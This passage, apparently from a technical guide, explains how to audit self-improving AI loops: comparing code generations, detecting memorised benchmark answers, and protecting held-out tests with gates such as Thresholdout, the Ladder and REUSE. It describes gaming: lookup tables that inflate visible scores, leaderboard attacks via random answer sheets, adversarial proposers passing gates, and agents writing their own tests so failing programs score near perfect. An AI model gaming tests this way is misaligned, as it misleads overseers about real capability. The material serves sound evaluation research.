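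These separate tests support the choice of step 130 better than V does. V peaked at 0.742 (95% confidence interval 0.685 to 0.797), so 100 prompts are too few to reliably separate versions with close values. The rule also mattered less for a larger, 27-billion-parameter model, whose final version was nearly as good as the chosen one on most tests and slightly better on one.

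## Comparing solutions across generations

Testing against known answers can show which saved version is better, but not why. To find the cause, someone has to compare each version with its parent, the version the loop changed to produce it, and trace the gain to a particular change. For code, prompts and stored memory, this means reading and testing the edits. Changes to weights can't be read this way, so they need other comparisons.

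### From a textual diff to the cause of a gain

Comparing solutions across generations requires the loop to save every version as it runs, along with its parent, its score and its result on each test item, and preferably the prompt and random seed that produced it. If the loop keeps only the final version, a check of its weights could miss memorisation that helped an earlier version win promotion, because recall can fade with further training. The language models in *Hubble* (2025) trained on text that contained planted, repeated passages, and their recall of those passages peaked after the last copy, then faded.

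The next step is a textual diff, a line-by-line record of what changed between parent and child. It shows a new lookup table immediately. But it also marks every line that uses a renamed variable, so one important change can get lost among dozens of cosmetic ones.

Comparing syntax trees removes much of this clutter. A syntax tree represents a program as a hierarchy of operations rather than as lines of text. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents*, compare two Python programs in three steps:

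1. They parse each program into a tree, which drops comments and formatting.
2. They delete print commands, sort named arguments and dictionary keys, and give variables, functions and classes standard names such as var1 and var2.
3. They write each tree out as text and measure how closely the two texts match. If the score is 1, they treat the programs as functionally identical.

They tried this on AIDE, an agent that builds machine-learning models by repeatedly revising its code. In one run of 30 programs for predicting house prices, 13 of the programs included only three distinct ones. Ten of the 30 evaluations therefore repeated earlier work, which is useful only for measuring noise.

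Two programs can have identical trees and still behave differently. For example, a date function might try formats in the order they appear in a dictionary. If a new version moves the month-first format ahead of the day-first one, it will read 03/04/2024 differently, but the trees will still match because the method sorts dictionary keys. The method also misses some real matches. Wang and colleagues mention that it treats two sets with the same elements in a different order as different code.

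Running parent and child on the same fresh inputs helps with both kinds of error. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) describes two route-planning programs that differ only in one function name. One always travels to the nearest remaining city and the other to the farthest. A standard syntax-tree measure gives them a similarity of 1.0, but comparing their routes reveals the difference.

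Programs can also produce identical outputs by different methods. Zhang and Lu developed BehaveSim to detect this. It records the sequence of partial solutions a program passes through and measures how closely two sequences match. For a sorting program, the partial solutions might be the list after each swap. The table gives the average similarity (1 means identical) for four kinds of program pairs.

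| Kind of pair | Example | Syntax tree | Outputs | Partial solutions (BehaveSim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar text, different steps, same result | Matrix multiplication with its loops in another order | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Similar text, different steps and result | One changed condition | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Different text, same steps and result | The same search written as a loop and as a function that calls itself | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
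| Different text and steps, same result | Quicksort and bubble sort | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Zhang and Lu picked these pairs to expose each measure's weaknesses, so the averages don't show how often each measure fails in practice. The right comparison depends on the claim. Comparing outputs is enough for a date function, which also has no partial solutions to compare. If the claim is that a search discovered a new algorithm, the comparison should include the steps too.

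After setting aside the cosmetic edits, the auditor undoes each remaining change separately, leaving the rest of the child alone, and scores the result again. If the score falls back, that change produced the gain. When results vary between runs, the auditor needs to repeat each test.

The last step is to compare the gain on visible items with the gain on hidden ones, since stored answers raise only the visible score.

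### Three generations of a date function

Suppose a new run of the booking-form loop starts with a function that gets 24 of the 40 visible strings and 120 of the 200 hidden ones right, or 60% of each. This time, the answer key has no mistakes. Generation 1 adds a lookup table with ten visible strings and their dates. Generation 2 renames the variables and checks for slashes before hyphens, and the loop keeps it because its rule accepts ties. Generation 3 adds a rule for abbreviated month names. The table compares each generation with the previous one.

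| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible score | 34 of 40 (+10) | 34 of 40 (no change) | 37 of 40 (+3) |
| Hidden score | 120 of 200 (no change) | 120 of 200 (no change) | 146 of 200 (+26) |
| Textual diff | A table of ten strings and a line that consults it | Changes to most lines | A few new lines |
| Syntax trees | The table remains | The renaming disappears, but the reordered checks remain | The new lines remain |
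| Outputs on 1,000 fresh strings | No differences | No differences | About 130 differences |
| Undoing the change | Loses ten visible strings and no hidden ones | Loses nothing | Loses three visible strings and 26 hidden ones |

The lookup table raised the visible score but fixed none of the 200 hidden strings. It supplied 10 of the 13 extra correct visible strings, more than any other change in the run. A real rule that fixed a quarter of all strings should also have fixed about 50 of the hidden ones. Removing the table's entries one at a time confirms that it only stores individual answers, because each entry accounts for exactly one string.

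In generation 2, the tree comparison still treats reordered checks as different because the order of checks sometimes matters. Tests on the 1,000 fresh strings show that the order has little or no effect here.

The visible score also understates the rule's effect in generation 3. The rule fixes 13% of the hidden strings, so it should fix about five of the 40 visible ones, yet the visible score rises by only three. The lookup table may already cover two of the strings the rule can handle. The auditor can test this by deleting the table from generation 3 and keeping the rule. If the explanation is correct, the visible score will fall to 29 of 40, or 72.5%, close to the hidden score of 73%.

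Because of overlaps like this, the effect of undoing a change depends on what else is in the program. The table is worth ten visible strings in generation 1 but only eight in generation 3. If two changes overlap completely, undoing either one alone has no effect and both look useless, so it is worth undoing changes together as well as separately.

An agent's memory needs the same inspection. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tested an agent that converts database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL and stores its experience as it works. On a fixed set of test items, its agreement with reference solutions rose from 0.141 to 0.153 by the sixth checkpoint. At that point, all 300 entries in the agent's memory were counter-examples, with no verified successes. The small gain may be real, but the agent can't have achieved it by reusing solutions that had worked.

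### What 121 recorded searches changed

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) made comparisons like these across 121 evolutionary searches over programs, each run for 100 iterations. The searches used four frameworks, including ShinkaEvolve, and five language models. They covered six mathematical problems, such as packing circles, and ten programming-contest problems scored on solution quality.

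The resulting dataset, EvoTrace, contains 10,672 programs with their parents, scores and prompts. A companion tool, EvoReplay, can rerun a saved step with the code, prompt or model changed. Pelleriti and colleagues excluded any search they could not rerun.

They sorted edits into nine types by reading samples, then had a language model label every edit:

| Edit type | What the edit does |
|---|---|
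| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numbers or settings but not the algorithm |
| Local refinement | Adjusts a routine without changing its role |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part with a different approach |
| Composition | Adds a component beside the existing ones |
| Efficiency | Does the same work with less computation |
| Bug fix | Corrects a defect |
| Pruning | Removes a part of the program |
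| Refactor | Reorganises code without changing what it does |
| External dependency | Adds or removes a software library |

About two thirds of edits received more than one label. Tuning was the most common label, but other types of edit were more likely to help. The odds that an edit raised the score were 3.58 times as high if it changed a software library, 1.61 times as high if it improved efficiency and 1.55 times as high if it changed the architecture.

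Tuning was still useful. It was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among all edits. Over a typical mathematical search, the best program became a third longer, while the number of numeric constants in it grew by 70%.

These results depend on the labelling model, so the paper's first author checked it by labelling 200 edits from three searches without seeing the model's labels. Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement, averaged 0.77 across the nine types (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two sets of labels differed in some way for about a quarter of the edits. Agreement was poor only for software libraries, the type with the highest odds ratio. That ratio is also based on only 104 edits. The first author had proposed the original categories, so an outside reader might agree with the model less often.

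Even a correct label can mislead about an edit's value. In one contest program, a "refactor" only moved a definition to an earlier line, yet the score rose by 9,248 points. The program was in C++, which requires some definitions to come before the code that uses them, so the parent version probably failed to compile. An auditor who discarded cosmetic-looking edits without running them would have missed the cause of this gain.

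The searches also spent effort undoing their own changes. In the median search, about 30% of added lines restored something the same lineage had deleted, typically five iterations earlier. One lineage changed a setting in its search procedure from 0.99992 to 0.99988, changed it back, and later deleted and restored the original value.

The paper's abstract describes the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to its appendix, the 30% also includes lines that returned with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing. The share of exact restorations is therefore probably lower. The rate rose over time in 118 of the 121 searches, which is less surprising than it sounds because the number of deleted lines that a new line could match kept growing.

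Wang and colleagues saw AIDE repeat mistakes in a similar way. In one case, it fixed one bug but introduced another, then brought back the first while fixing the second. Its repair instructions included the faulty parent but no earlier history. Like renamed copies, restored code wastes evaluations and gets extra chances at a lucky score.

Most programs in a search have no effect on the final result. In EvoTrace, the lineage from the starting program to the best one had a median depth of six for mathematical problems and four for contest problems. An auditor may therefore need to read only a handful of diffs, instead of a hundred, to explain a final score.

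### Replaying, retuning and re-scoring

A diff along the winning lineage shows what changed, but not whether the search could make the same improvement again. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 notable programs, most of which had set a new best score, and gave a model the exact prompt that had produced each one, ten times over. The new programs usually ran without errors, and hardly any were identical to the originals. Their median score was 76% of the original.

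The researchers conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the program is not. The 76% figure is weak evidence for this because it compares scores rather than gains. If the parent scored 70, the original child 100 and the replay 76, the replay would have recovered only 6 of the 30 points gained. In one of the paper's examples, replays reached 96% of the original's score, but the researchers describe the result as a return to the parent.

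The researchers also measured how much tuning alone could achieve. They took 36 programs from the middle of searches and had a model choose up to eight numbers in each. A standard optimiser then tried 24 combinations of values for those numbers, leaving the rest of the program unchanged. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. Of the 15 they compared with the final result of the same search, 13 matched or beat it. The largest gain came on a geometry problem, where the full search reached 0.521 and tuning a program from the middle of it reached 0.886.

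So on these mathematical problems, an optimiser that needs little compute could have produced much of the later iterations' improvement. We can't conclude the same about the earlier iterations, because the programs that the optimiser tuned already contained what the search had discovered by then. A gain from tuning can still be a real result, for example when the goal is to find one good packing of circles.

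Contest programs also have to work on new inputs, so Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored 30 of those results on private tests. Roughly a third improved, nine got worse and the rest did not change. The researchers say that two of the four frameworks overfit on at least 30% of their problems, but in one of their tables three frameworks did, with losses on 3 of 8, 3 of 9 and 2 of 6 problems.

The size of the losses matters more than their number. Six of the nine were between 1 and 69 rating points, and the smallest are hardly evidence of overfitting. Two others exceeded 1,600 points. On one contest problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved on the public tests, but on the private tests OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

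Comparing solutions across generations is harder when a model rewrites the whole program at each step. On one contest problem, in 20% of its code changes, one model only put new numbers into an earlier line. When the same model returned whole programs instead of diffs, the share fell to 2%. A full rewrite can hide the same tuning in reworded code, so the drop may not mean that the search became more inventive.

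Large rewrites, which were the norm in CodeEvolve, also make it hard to undo one part without breaking another. An auditor can still treat the whole rewrite as one change and compare its outputs and hidden score with the parent's, but this shows whether the rewrite helped, not which part did.

### Item-by-item changes between checkpoints

Subtracting a parent model's weights from its child's gives millions or billions of small differences. A memorised answer may be spread across many of them and mixed with real improvements, so an auditor can't look it up in a table or remove it by undoing a single change. The auditor can instead compare how the two models behave.

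The closest equivalent of a diff between two model generations is a list of the test items on which their results differ. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong, because the two can cancel out in an average. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports that two versions of the model Marin 8B had the same accuracy on 2,719 biomedical questions, even though 86 answers had changed from wrong to right and 86 from right to wrong.

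Newly right and newly wrong answers usually cancel out only partly. For another model, Olmo 3 7B, 328 answers became right and 147 became wrong over the last 60% of training. Accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points, but more than 17% of the results changed.

On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are just guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. If its accuracy is a before training and a′ afterwards, and the guesses are independent, the expected share of items that change by chance in each direction is

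(1 − a) × (1 − a′) / (k − 1)

With four options and 60% accuracy both times, the chance rate is 5.3% of items in each direction. A model that repeats the same guess will change fewer answers than this, so subtracting the chance rate also removes some real changes.

When questions have no answer options, repeated attempts can separate luck from ability. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) studied 18 training runs that started from two small base models. It sampled each trained model 64 times per mathematics problem and focused on problems that the base model rarely solved. Of the variation in which problems improved, 28% to 36% was shared by runs from the same base model, 5% to 7% was sampling noise, and the remaining 57% to 67% was specific to each run.

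One training run is therefore a poor guide to which items a method will improve. If an item improves in several independent runs, the gain is less likely to be due to chance, though the shared base model could still have memorised the answer. Duan found similar agreement on problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions. For one of the two base models, these problems were newer than the data behind its training runs, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the agreement.

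### Reworded and renumbered questions

An auditor can also test for memorized answers by changing the questions. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) replaced the numbers in competition problems and gave models up to five versions of each. DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, scored 92.3% on the original problems from one contest and 85.7% on the renumbered ones. Yao and colleagues interpret such drops as a sign that the training overfitted to particular numbers.

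However, the base model already did worse on the renumbered problems before reinforcement learning, scoring 27.4% on them and 33.4% on the originals. Training then added 58.9 percentage points on the original problems and 58.3 on the renumbered ones, so almost all of the gain carried over. The initial gap might exist because the base model had seen the originals, or because the new numbers make the problems harder.

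Yao and colleagues recommend a stricter score that gives credit only when a model solves every version of a problem. DAPO-Qwen-32B falls to 69.8% on it. But this score isn't comparable with the score on the original problems, because even a model that had memorized no answers and had a 90% chance of solving each version would solve all five only 59% of the time if its errors were independent.

Rewording test questions can fail to reveal most of a model's memorisation. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deliberately trained four small models on 100 grade-school mathematics questions and left out another 100. The training changed performance on both groups, and in one run performance on the left-out questions fell by 34 points. They therefore subtracted the change on the left-out questions from the change on the trained ones.

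By this measure, the trained questions gained an average of 25 points in their original wording and 19 points in wording the models had never seen. An auditor who compared only the two wordings would see a gap of 6 points and miss the other 19, about three quarters of the effect. That fraction is an imprecise estimate, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%.

Rewording multiple-choice questions can fail to reveal that a model was trained on them if the answer options stay the same. When Opoku and Banahene trained a model on science questions and their correct answers, its advantage was about 48 points on the original questions and 50 points on reworded questions with the same options. When they reworded the options too, the advantage fell to about 20 points.

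The owner of a self-training loop can use the stronger comparison, because the owner knows which items the loop could see:

(child − parent on visible items) − (child − parent on hidden items)

For the date function, this difference is 25 points in generation 1 and zero in generation 2. In generation 3 it is −5.5 points, because the table had already produced some of the visible gain. The subtraction can also miss memorisation that spreads between items. In another of Opoku and Banahene's experiments, models trained on half of a question bank gained an advantage on the bank's original wording, even in the half they hadn't seen. If training helps on hidden items because they share a style with the visible ones, the subtraction removes that benefit along with any real improvement.

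A single answer that changes when the question is reworded proves little. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions with random sampling switched off. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but for some models, the answers to more than 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, in both directions. An auditor should therefore give the parent and child the same paraphrases and check whether the child loses more of its correct answers than the parent does.

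### Matching a model's outputs against the test

A model sometimes writes out part of what it has memorised. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with the earlier Kimi K3 on command-line tasks whose hidden tests contain rules that the instructions leave out. During normal work, the newer model stated such a rule on 9 of 63 tasks and the older one on 1. When the researchers had the models list their instructions, the newer model included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and the older one on 6.

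One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but didn't specify vocal ranges. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. This single case is weak evidence, because a model might guess a musical convention like this and because a model judge did the counting. The difference between the two models is stronger evidence, although a more capable model may also guess more rules correctly.

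Long exact matches are less likely to be coincidental. In another experiment in the same paper, base models kept writing after they had answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval with their reference solutions, including a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

A model can use a memorised answer without reciting the question, and its probabilities may reveal this when its text doesn't. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) takes answers that a model wrote after reinforcement learning and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the numbers in them before and after that training. It does this for a public mathematics benchmark and for newly generated calculations. If the model already gave high probabilities to the benchmark's answers before reinforcement learning, but not to the new ones, some of the later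 gain probably comes from memorised answers.

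## Held-out tests that a loop can query without learning them

Comparing generations often means scoring them on held-out items, and the scores are reliable only if nothing about those items has shaped the system. The safest approach is to keep the items away from the loop until the run is over. The owner may still want to use them during the run, because a loop that accepts changes based only on its development score will keep many that don't help. But every answer the loop gets from the held-out set reveals something about the items.

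### One final test or a gate in every round

A final test is a held-out set that the owner opens once, after choosing the version to report. Nothing in the run can have depended on its items, so ordinary statistics apply however many candidates the loop tried. With 200 pass/fail items, for example, the score will be within about 7 points of the true pass rate 95% of the time. But the owner can't use a final test to guide the run, and it works only once, because if the owner sees a disappointing score, changes a setting and tests again on the same items, the first result has shaped the second version.

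A gate is a held-out set used in every round to decide whether to promote a candidate. It can stop a harmful change before later changes build on it. But this repeated use is adaptive reuse, so information about the set's items gradually enters the system.

Kaggle competitions use separate test items for the public leaderboard and the final ranking. In the photo-quality competition that *The Ladder* analyses, 3,600 items determined the leaderboard and another 8,400 determined the final ranking. The owner of a self-training loop can divide a held-out set in the same way.

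A gate that returns only "accept" or "reject", without a score, still leaks information about the test. The loop that stored answers to 100 yes/no questions learned the whole answer key just from whether each change raised the score.

*The Ladder* describes a less obvious attack, in which someone submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that get at least half the questions right, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The kept sheets agree with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 100 sheets and 100 questions, the vote should get about 70 questions right, even though it is no better than guessing on new ones. Few real loops search this way, but any loop that builds on accepted changes can inflate its test score somewhat through the same effect.

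### Releasing less about the held-out items

Two methods from 2015 let people query a held-out set many times by limiting what each query reveals. The first is the reusable holdout of Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. An analyst can use a training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each model the analyst submits, the algorithm compares its average score on the two sets:

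1. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the algorithm returns the training score. The analyst already knew that score, so the only new information is that the two sets roughly agree.
2. If the scores differ by more, the model has probably overfitted to the training set. The algorithm returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
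3. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. The noise hides the effect of any single item, a property called differential privacy. In the stored-answer loop, one changed answer moves the score by one point, and with enough noise nobody can tell whether the change was right.

If the holdout set is large enough, then with high probability every answer is close to the model's true score. The total number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of queries that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

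Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with nothing to learn. They made a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each. Every example had 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin flip. The analyst selected 500 variables, choosing only from those that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined them into a classifier. Its true accuracy was 50%, but it scored over 63% on both the training set and the ordinary holdout set, so comparing the two scores would not have revealed the problem. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. In a second experiment, where 20 variables carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

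The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, and the proof's requirements are too conservative for sizing a practical test. Under the proof's constants, keeping 100 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% probability would take about 1.4 million holdout items, even with a budget of one.

The second method, the Ladder, is for people who only need to know the best score so far. When a submission beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With steps of 5 points, the stored-answer loop would learn nothing by changing one answer at a time, and the best score could rise only about 20 times, no matter how many submissions there are.

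An ordinary leaderboard's error under attack can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's error grows only with a power of the logarithm of that number. The Ladder's guarantee is still loose. With 10-point steps and about 5,200 items, the reported best score after 100 submissions is guaranteed only to be within 20 points of the true best, with 95% probability.

In practice it did much better. When *The Ladder* simulated the random-sheet attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard's scores were strongly inflated, while the Ladder's were off by no more than chance would be expected to produce among that many random submissions. On 1,785 real submissions to the photo-quality competition, the two leaderboards ranked the entrants almost identically. The protection therefore did little harm to honest entrants, although they had barely overfitted to the ordinary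 leaderboard either.

The Ladder's protection weakens when one participant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An owner who runs ten loops against one held-out set and shares results among the loops has a similar problem.

Dwork and colleagues also measure how much yes/no answers leak by counting the possible sequences of answers, much as Bertran and colleagues later did for research agents. Suppose an analyst has received 50 answers, at most three of which were "yes". Only 20,876 such sequences are possible, and each leads to one particular next question. If each of those questions has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a misleading "yes", the chance that the question the analyst actually asks gets one is at most 20,876 in a million,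 or about 2%.

*The Generic Holdout* (2018) also limits the holdout's answers to yes or no. It proposes that scientists form hypotheses on separate exploration data and use the holdout only to confirm them. A self-training loop can do the same by finding changes on development data and confirming them with a held-out gate.

### An error budget for every possible history

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the counting argument to self-training loops. Its method, REUSE, guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a true improvement. This guarantee covers all three sources of false promotion, including adaptive reuse. The owner draws a fixed set of test items before the run starts, and each round of the loop then has four steps.

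REUSE runs the candidate and the current system on the same items in a paired comparison, and counts only the items where one passes and the other fails. If the two systems disagree on 10% of 2,000 items, the comparison uses 200 items.

A candidate that is no better than the current system wins each disagreement with a probability of at most one half. REUSE therefore uses a **sign test**, which calculates how likely a fair coin would be to produce at least as many wins as the candidate did. For 123 wins out of 200, the probability is about 0.0007. The candidate passes if this probability is below its error budget.

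**Decision-only feedback.** The proposing model can see which candidate REUSE promoted, if any, but not test scores or results on individual test items. It can use development data without restriction.

**Budget over histories.** Because the proposing model sees only decisions, the test items can influence its candidates only through the history of those decisions. For any given history, the candidates would be the same whatever the items were, so the sign test is valid for them. The remaining risk is that the run follows one of the histories in which the test happens to be wrong. REUSE limits this risk by giving every comparison in every possible history a share of α:

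budget per comparison = α / [ t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

Here t is the round, p is the number of promotions so far and K is the number of candidates per round. C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions. Each of those promotions could have gone to any of K candidates, which gives C(t−1, p) × K^p histories. The last factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The first two factors spread α over rounds and promotion counts so the shares sum to at most α, however long the run lasts.

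With α = 0.05 and K = 8, the budget in round 1 is 0.05 / (2 × 2 × 1 × 8), or about 0.0016. By round 50, after three promotions, there are 9.4 million possible histories and the budget has fallen to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Half of each budget goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

Sun and colleagues also derive the smallest true gain that the test can reliably detect. If the two systems disagree on a share d of the n items, it is approximately

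√( 2d × ln(2 / budget) / n )

The table applies this to 2,000 items and 10% disagreement.

| | Round 1, no promotions | Round 50, three promotions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible histories | 1 | 9.4 million |
| Budget per comparison | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Smallest detectable gain | 2.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Wins needed in 200 disagreements | 123 | 154 |

The budget shrinks by a factor of about 120 billion, but the detectable gain only roughly doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the budget. With 10,000 items, the two gains would be 1.2 and 2.6 points.

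REUSE is most likely to reject a real improvement when the edit is small and comes late in a run. Suppose a candidate in round 50 fixes 40 of the 2,000 items and breaks none. A fair coin would produce 40 wins in a row about once in a trillion attempts, yet REUSE would reject the candidate because, even with no losses, it would need at least 48 wins.

Sun and colleagues show that a similar increase is unavoidable for a broad class of threshold rules. They construct a proposer that attaches a random quirk to each candidate. A quirk has no effect on average, but it helps or hurts on the particular test items. The proposer adds just enough real improvement that a candidate passes only if its quirk helps, and it records the quirks of the promoted candidates. Finally, it submits a candidate whose only change is to add all those quirks again. This candidate is not actually better, but it scores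 well enough to pass unless the threshold has risen enough with each promotion. The proposer needs only accept/reject answers to do this.

### What the guarantee cost in one experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on one classification task, predicting forest cover type from map data such as elevation and soil. In each round, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a machine-learning program. They ran each method 30 times with 2,000 test items and 30 times with 10,000, for 200 rounds per run. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 separate examples.

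The table compares REUSE with four of the seven other rules. Best-of-eight promotes the candidate with the largest gain on the test items. Elite does the same but starts each round from one of the four best versions so far. The other two rules use significance tests. One allows each candidate a 5% chance of error, and the stricter one divides the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons in a run.

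| Rule | Final gain, 2,000 items | False promotions | Final gain, 10,000 items | False promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-eight | 7.04 points | 75 of 390 | 7.19 points | 71 of 426 |
| Elite | 6.72 | 89 of 429 | 6.85 | 59 of 410 |
| 5% per candidate | 6.45 | 4 of 193 | 7.23 | 3 of 243 |
| 5% per run, divided equally | 2.35 | 0 of 38 | 6.90 | 0 of 194 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 of 97 | 7.19 | 0 of 177 |

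Elite with 2,000 items had the highest share of false promotions, at 20.7%. REUSE made none and matched the best final gains. But false promotions did little lasting harm on this task, since best-of-eight made many and still produced an equally good system. The main benefit of REUSE here was a promotion log that people could trust.

REUSE gained much more than the equal division, which is surprising because its budget can become far smaller. It did so partly because it first developed changes on 20,000 development examples and submitted a candidate to the gate only when it looked clearly better on them. In a follow-up set of runs with 2,000 test items, it submitted about four candidates per run. Only those submissions count as rounds in the formula, and K is 1 because REUSE submits one candidate at a time. At the fourth submission, after three promotions, the smallest detectable gain is therefore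 about 3.1 points instead of 5.7.

When REUSE instead submitted a candidate in every round, it still made no false promotions, but with 2,000 items it made only one promotion per run, down from 3.2 in the main experiment. The good results therefore depend on plenty of development data, which many loops lack. They also depend partly on four exceptional REUSE runs with 2,000 items, which gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, more than any run of another method. The other 26 REUSE runs averaged about 6.5.

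To isolate the effect of the gate, Sun and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they cut the development set to 500 examples and relaxed the screening so that more poor candidates reached the gate. In ten runs, the gate rejected all nine candidates that were no better than the current system, and none of its 47 promotions was false. When the researchers promoted every submitted candidate without testing it, six promotions were false, in five of the ten runs. Final gains were similar with and without the gate.

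REUSE also adds up its lower bounds to certify a minimum total gain. With 2,000 items, this certificate averaged 0.92 points when the real gain was about 7 points. A direct comparison of the final system with the starting one, again corrected for possible histories, certified 3.1 points. Both certificates were valid in every run, but an owner will still learn more about the size of a gain from a final test.

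### Weaker promises and looser gates

Some rules for accepting changes give weaker guarantees than REUSE, so they can accept more changes. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each comparison as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and, at each disagreement, bets half of the current stake on the candidate winning, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. It promotes the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the candidate is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

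PACE can stop as soon as the evidence is clear, which saves evaluations. In an experiment with 40 reused items and no real gain available, the keep-if-better rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, while PACE accepted almost none. But PACE's 5% limit on false promotions applies to each candidate separately, so 200 useless candidates could still produce up to ten false promotions on average. The proof also doesn't cover candidates shaped by earlier results on the same items.

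*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that separates proposing a change from confirming it and accepts the change only if the evidence fits a risk budget for the whole run.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes TRUST, a method that limits the expected share of bad promotions instead of trying to prevent all of them. A promotion counts as bad if it lowers performance by at least a chosen tolerance. Each promotion allows a few more errors within the same permitted share, so after four promotions TRUST can test the next candidate up to five times as leniently as it otherwise would. Under REUSE, by contrast, each promotion makes later tests stricter.

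Across three benchmarks and two models, an average of 2.78% of promotions made the system worse with TRUST, compared with 45.59% with the keep-if-better rule. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the methods tested, at 24.84 points.

When a test item has appeared in an earlier round, TRUST requires a better result on it, by a margin the owner chooses. However, its guarantee holds only if that margin is at least as large as the true bias from reuse, which the owner doesn't know. REUSE avoids this guess by restricting feedback to decisions and counting the histories those decisions can produce.

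### When agents write their own tests

All of these gates depend on the loop being unable to change the test. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write both the program they are improving and the tests for it. The agents wrote programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, an agent could edit its program and its tests, and the tests returned a self-score from 0 to 1. The researchers separately measured how well each program played in games hidden from the agent, which had altered conditions, such as sometimes repeating the player's last action.

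Seven models played all five games, producing 35 final programs. All 35 had self-scores of at least 0.70, and 27 had self-scores of 0.90 or more, but 15 played worse than random button presses. GPT-5.5's programs scored a perfect 1.00 on its own tests in all five games. In the actual games, its Pong program got the lowest possible score, −21, and its Seaquest program scored 0, compared with 68 for random play.

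Some agents never found a good strategy and wrote tests that their poor programs could pass. Others found a good strategy and later overwrote it, but they changed their tests along with the program, and the tests continued to pass. In one run of the brick-breaking game Breakout, a program's hidden score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while its self-score stayed near 1.00.

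Making the agents' tests stricter did not reliably help. Guo and colleagues tried two rules separately. One allowed only edits that strengthened the tests, and the other required programs to beat a trivial baseline. For four of the six models in this comparison, each rule gave lower average Breakout scores than no rule. An agent can write harder tests that still don't resemble the real game, and a program can beat a trivial baseline while playing worse than its predecessor.

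A simple inequality explains why no clever use of uninformative tests can solve this. A gate can make two kinds of error. It can reject a candidate that is at least as good as the current system, or accept one that is worse. Guo and colleagues show that

false-rejection rate + false-acceptance rate ≥ 1 − TV

TV is the total variation distance between the evidence from good candidates and the evidence from bad ones. It is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any observable result. TV is 0 if the evidence looks the same for both groups and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

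Whatever rule a gate uses, "the gate accepts" is one of those results, so the probability of acceptance can't differ between good and bad candidates by more than TV. A gate that accepts nearly all good candidates must therefore also accept many bad ones unless TV is large.

Suppose 99% of good candidates and 95% of bad ones pass their own tests, and the gate uses only those results. The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' results is then 0.04, so the share of good candidates rejected and the share of bad ones accepted must add up to at least 96%. Accepting every candidate that passes gives error rates of 1% and 95%, while rejecting everything gives 100% and 0%. If an outside check passed 90% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones, accepting those that pass it would reduce the total to 30%.

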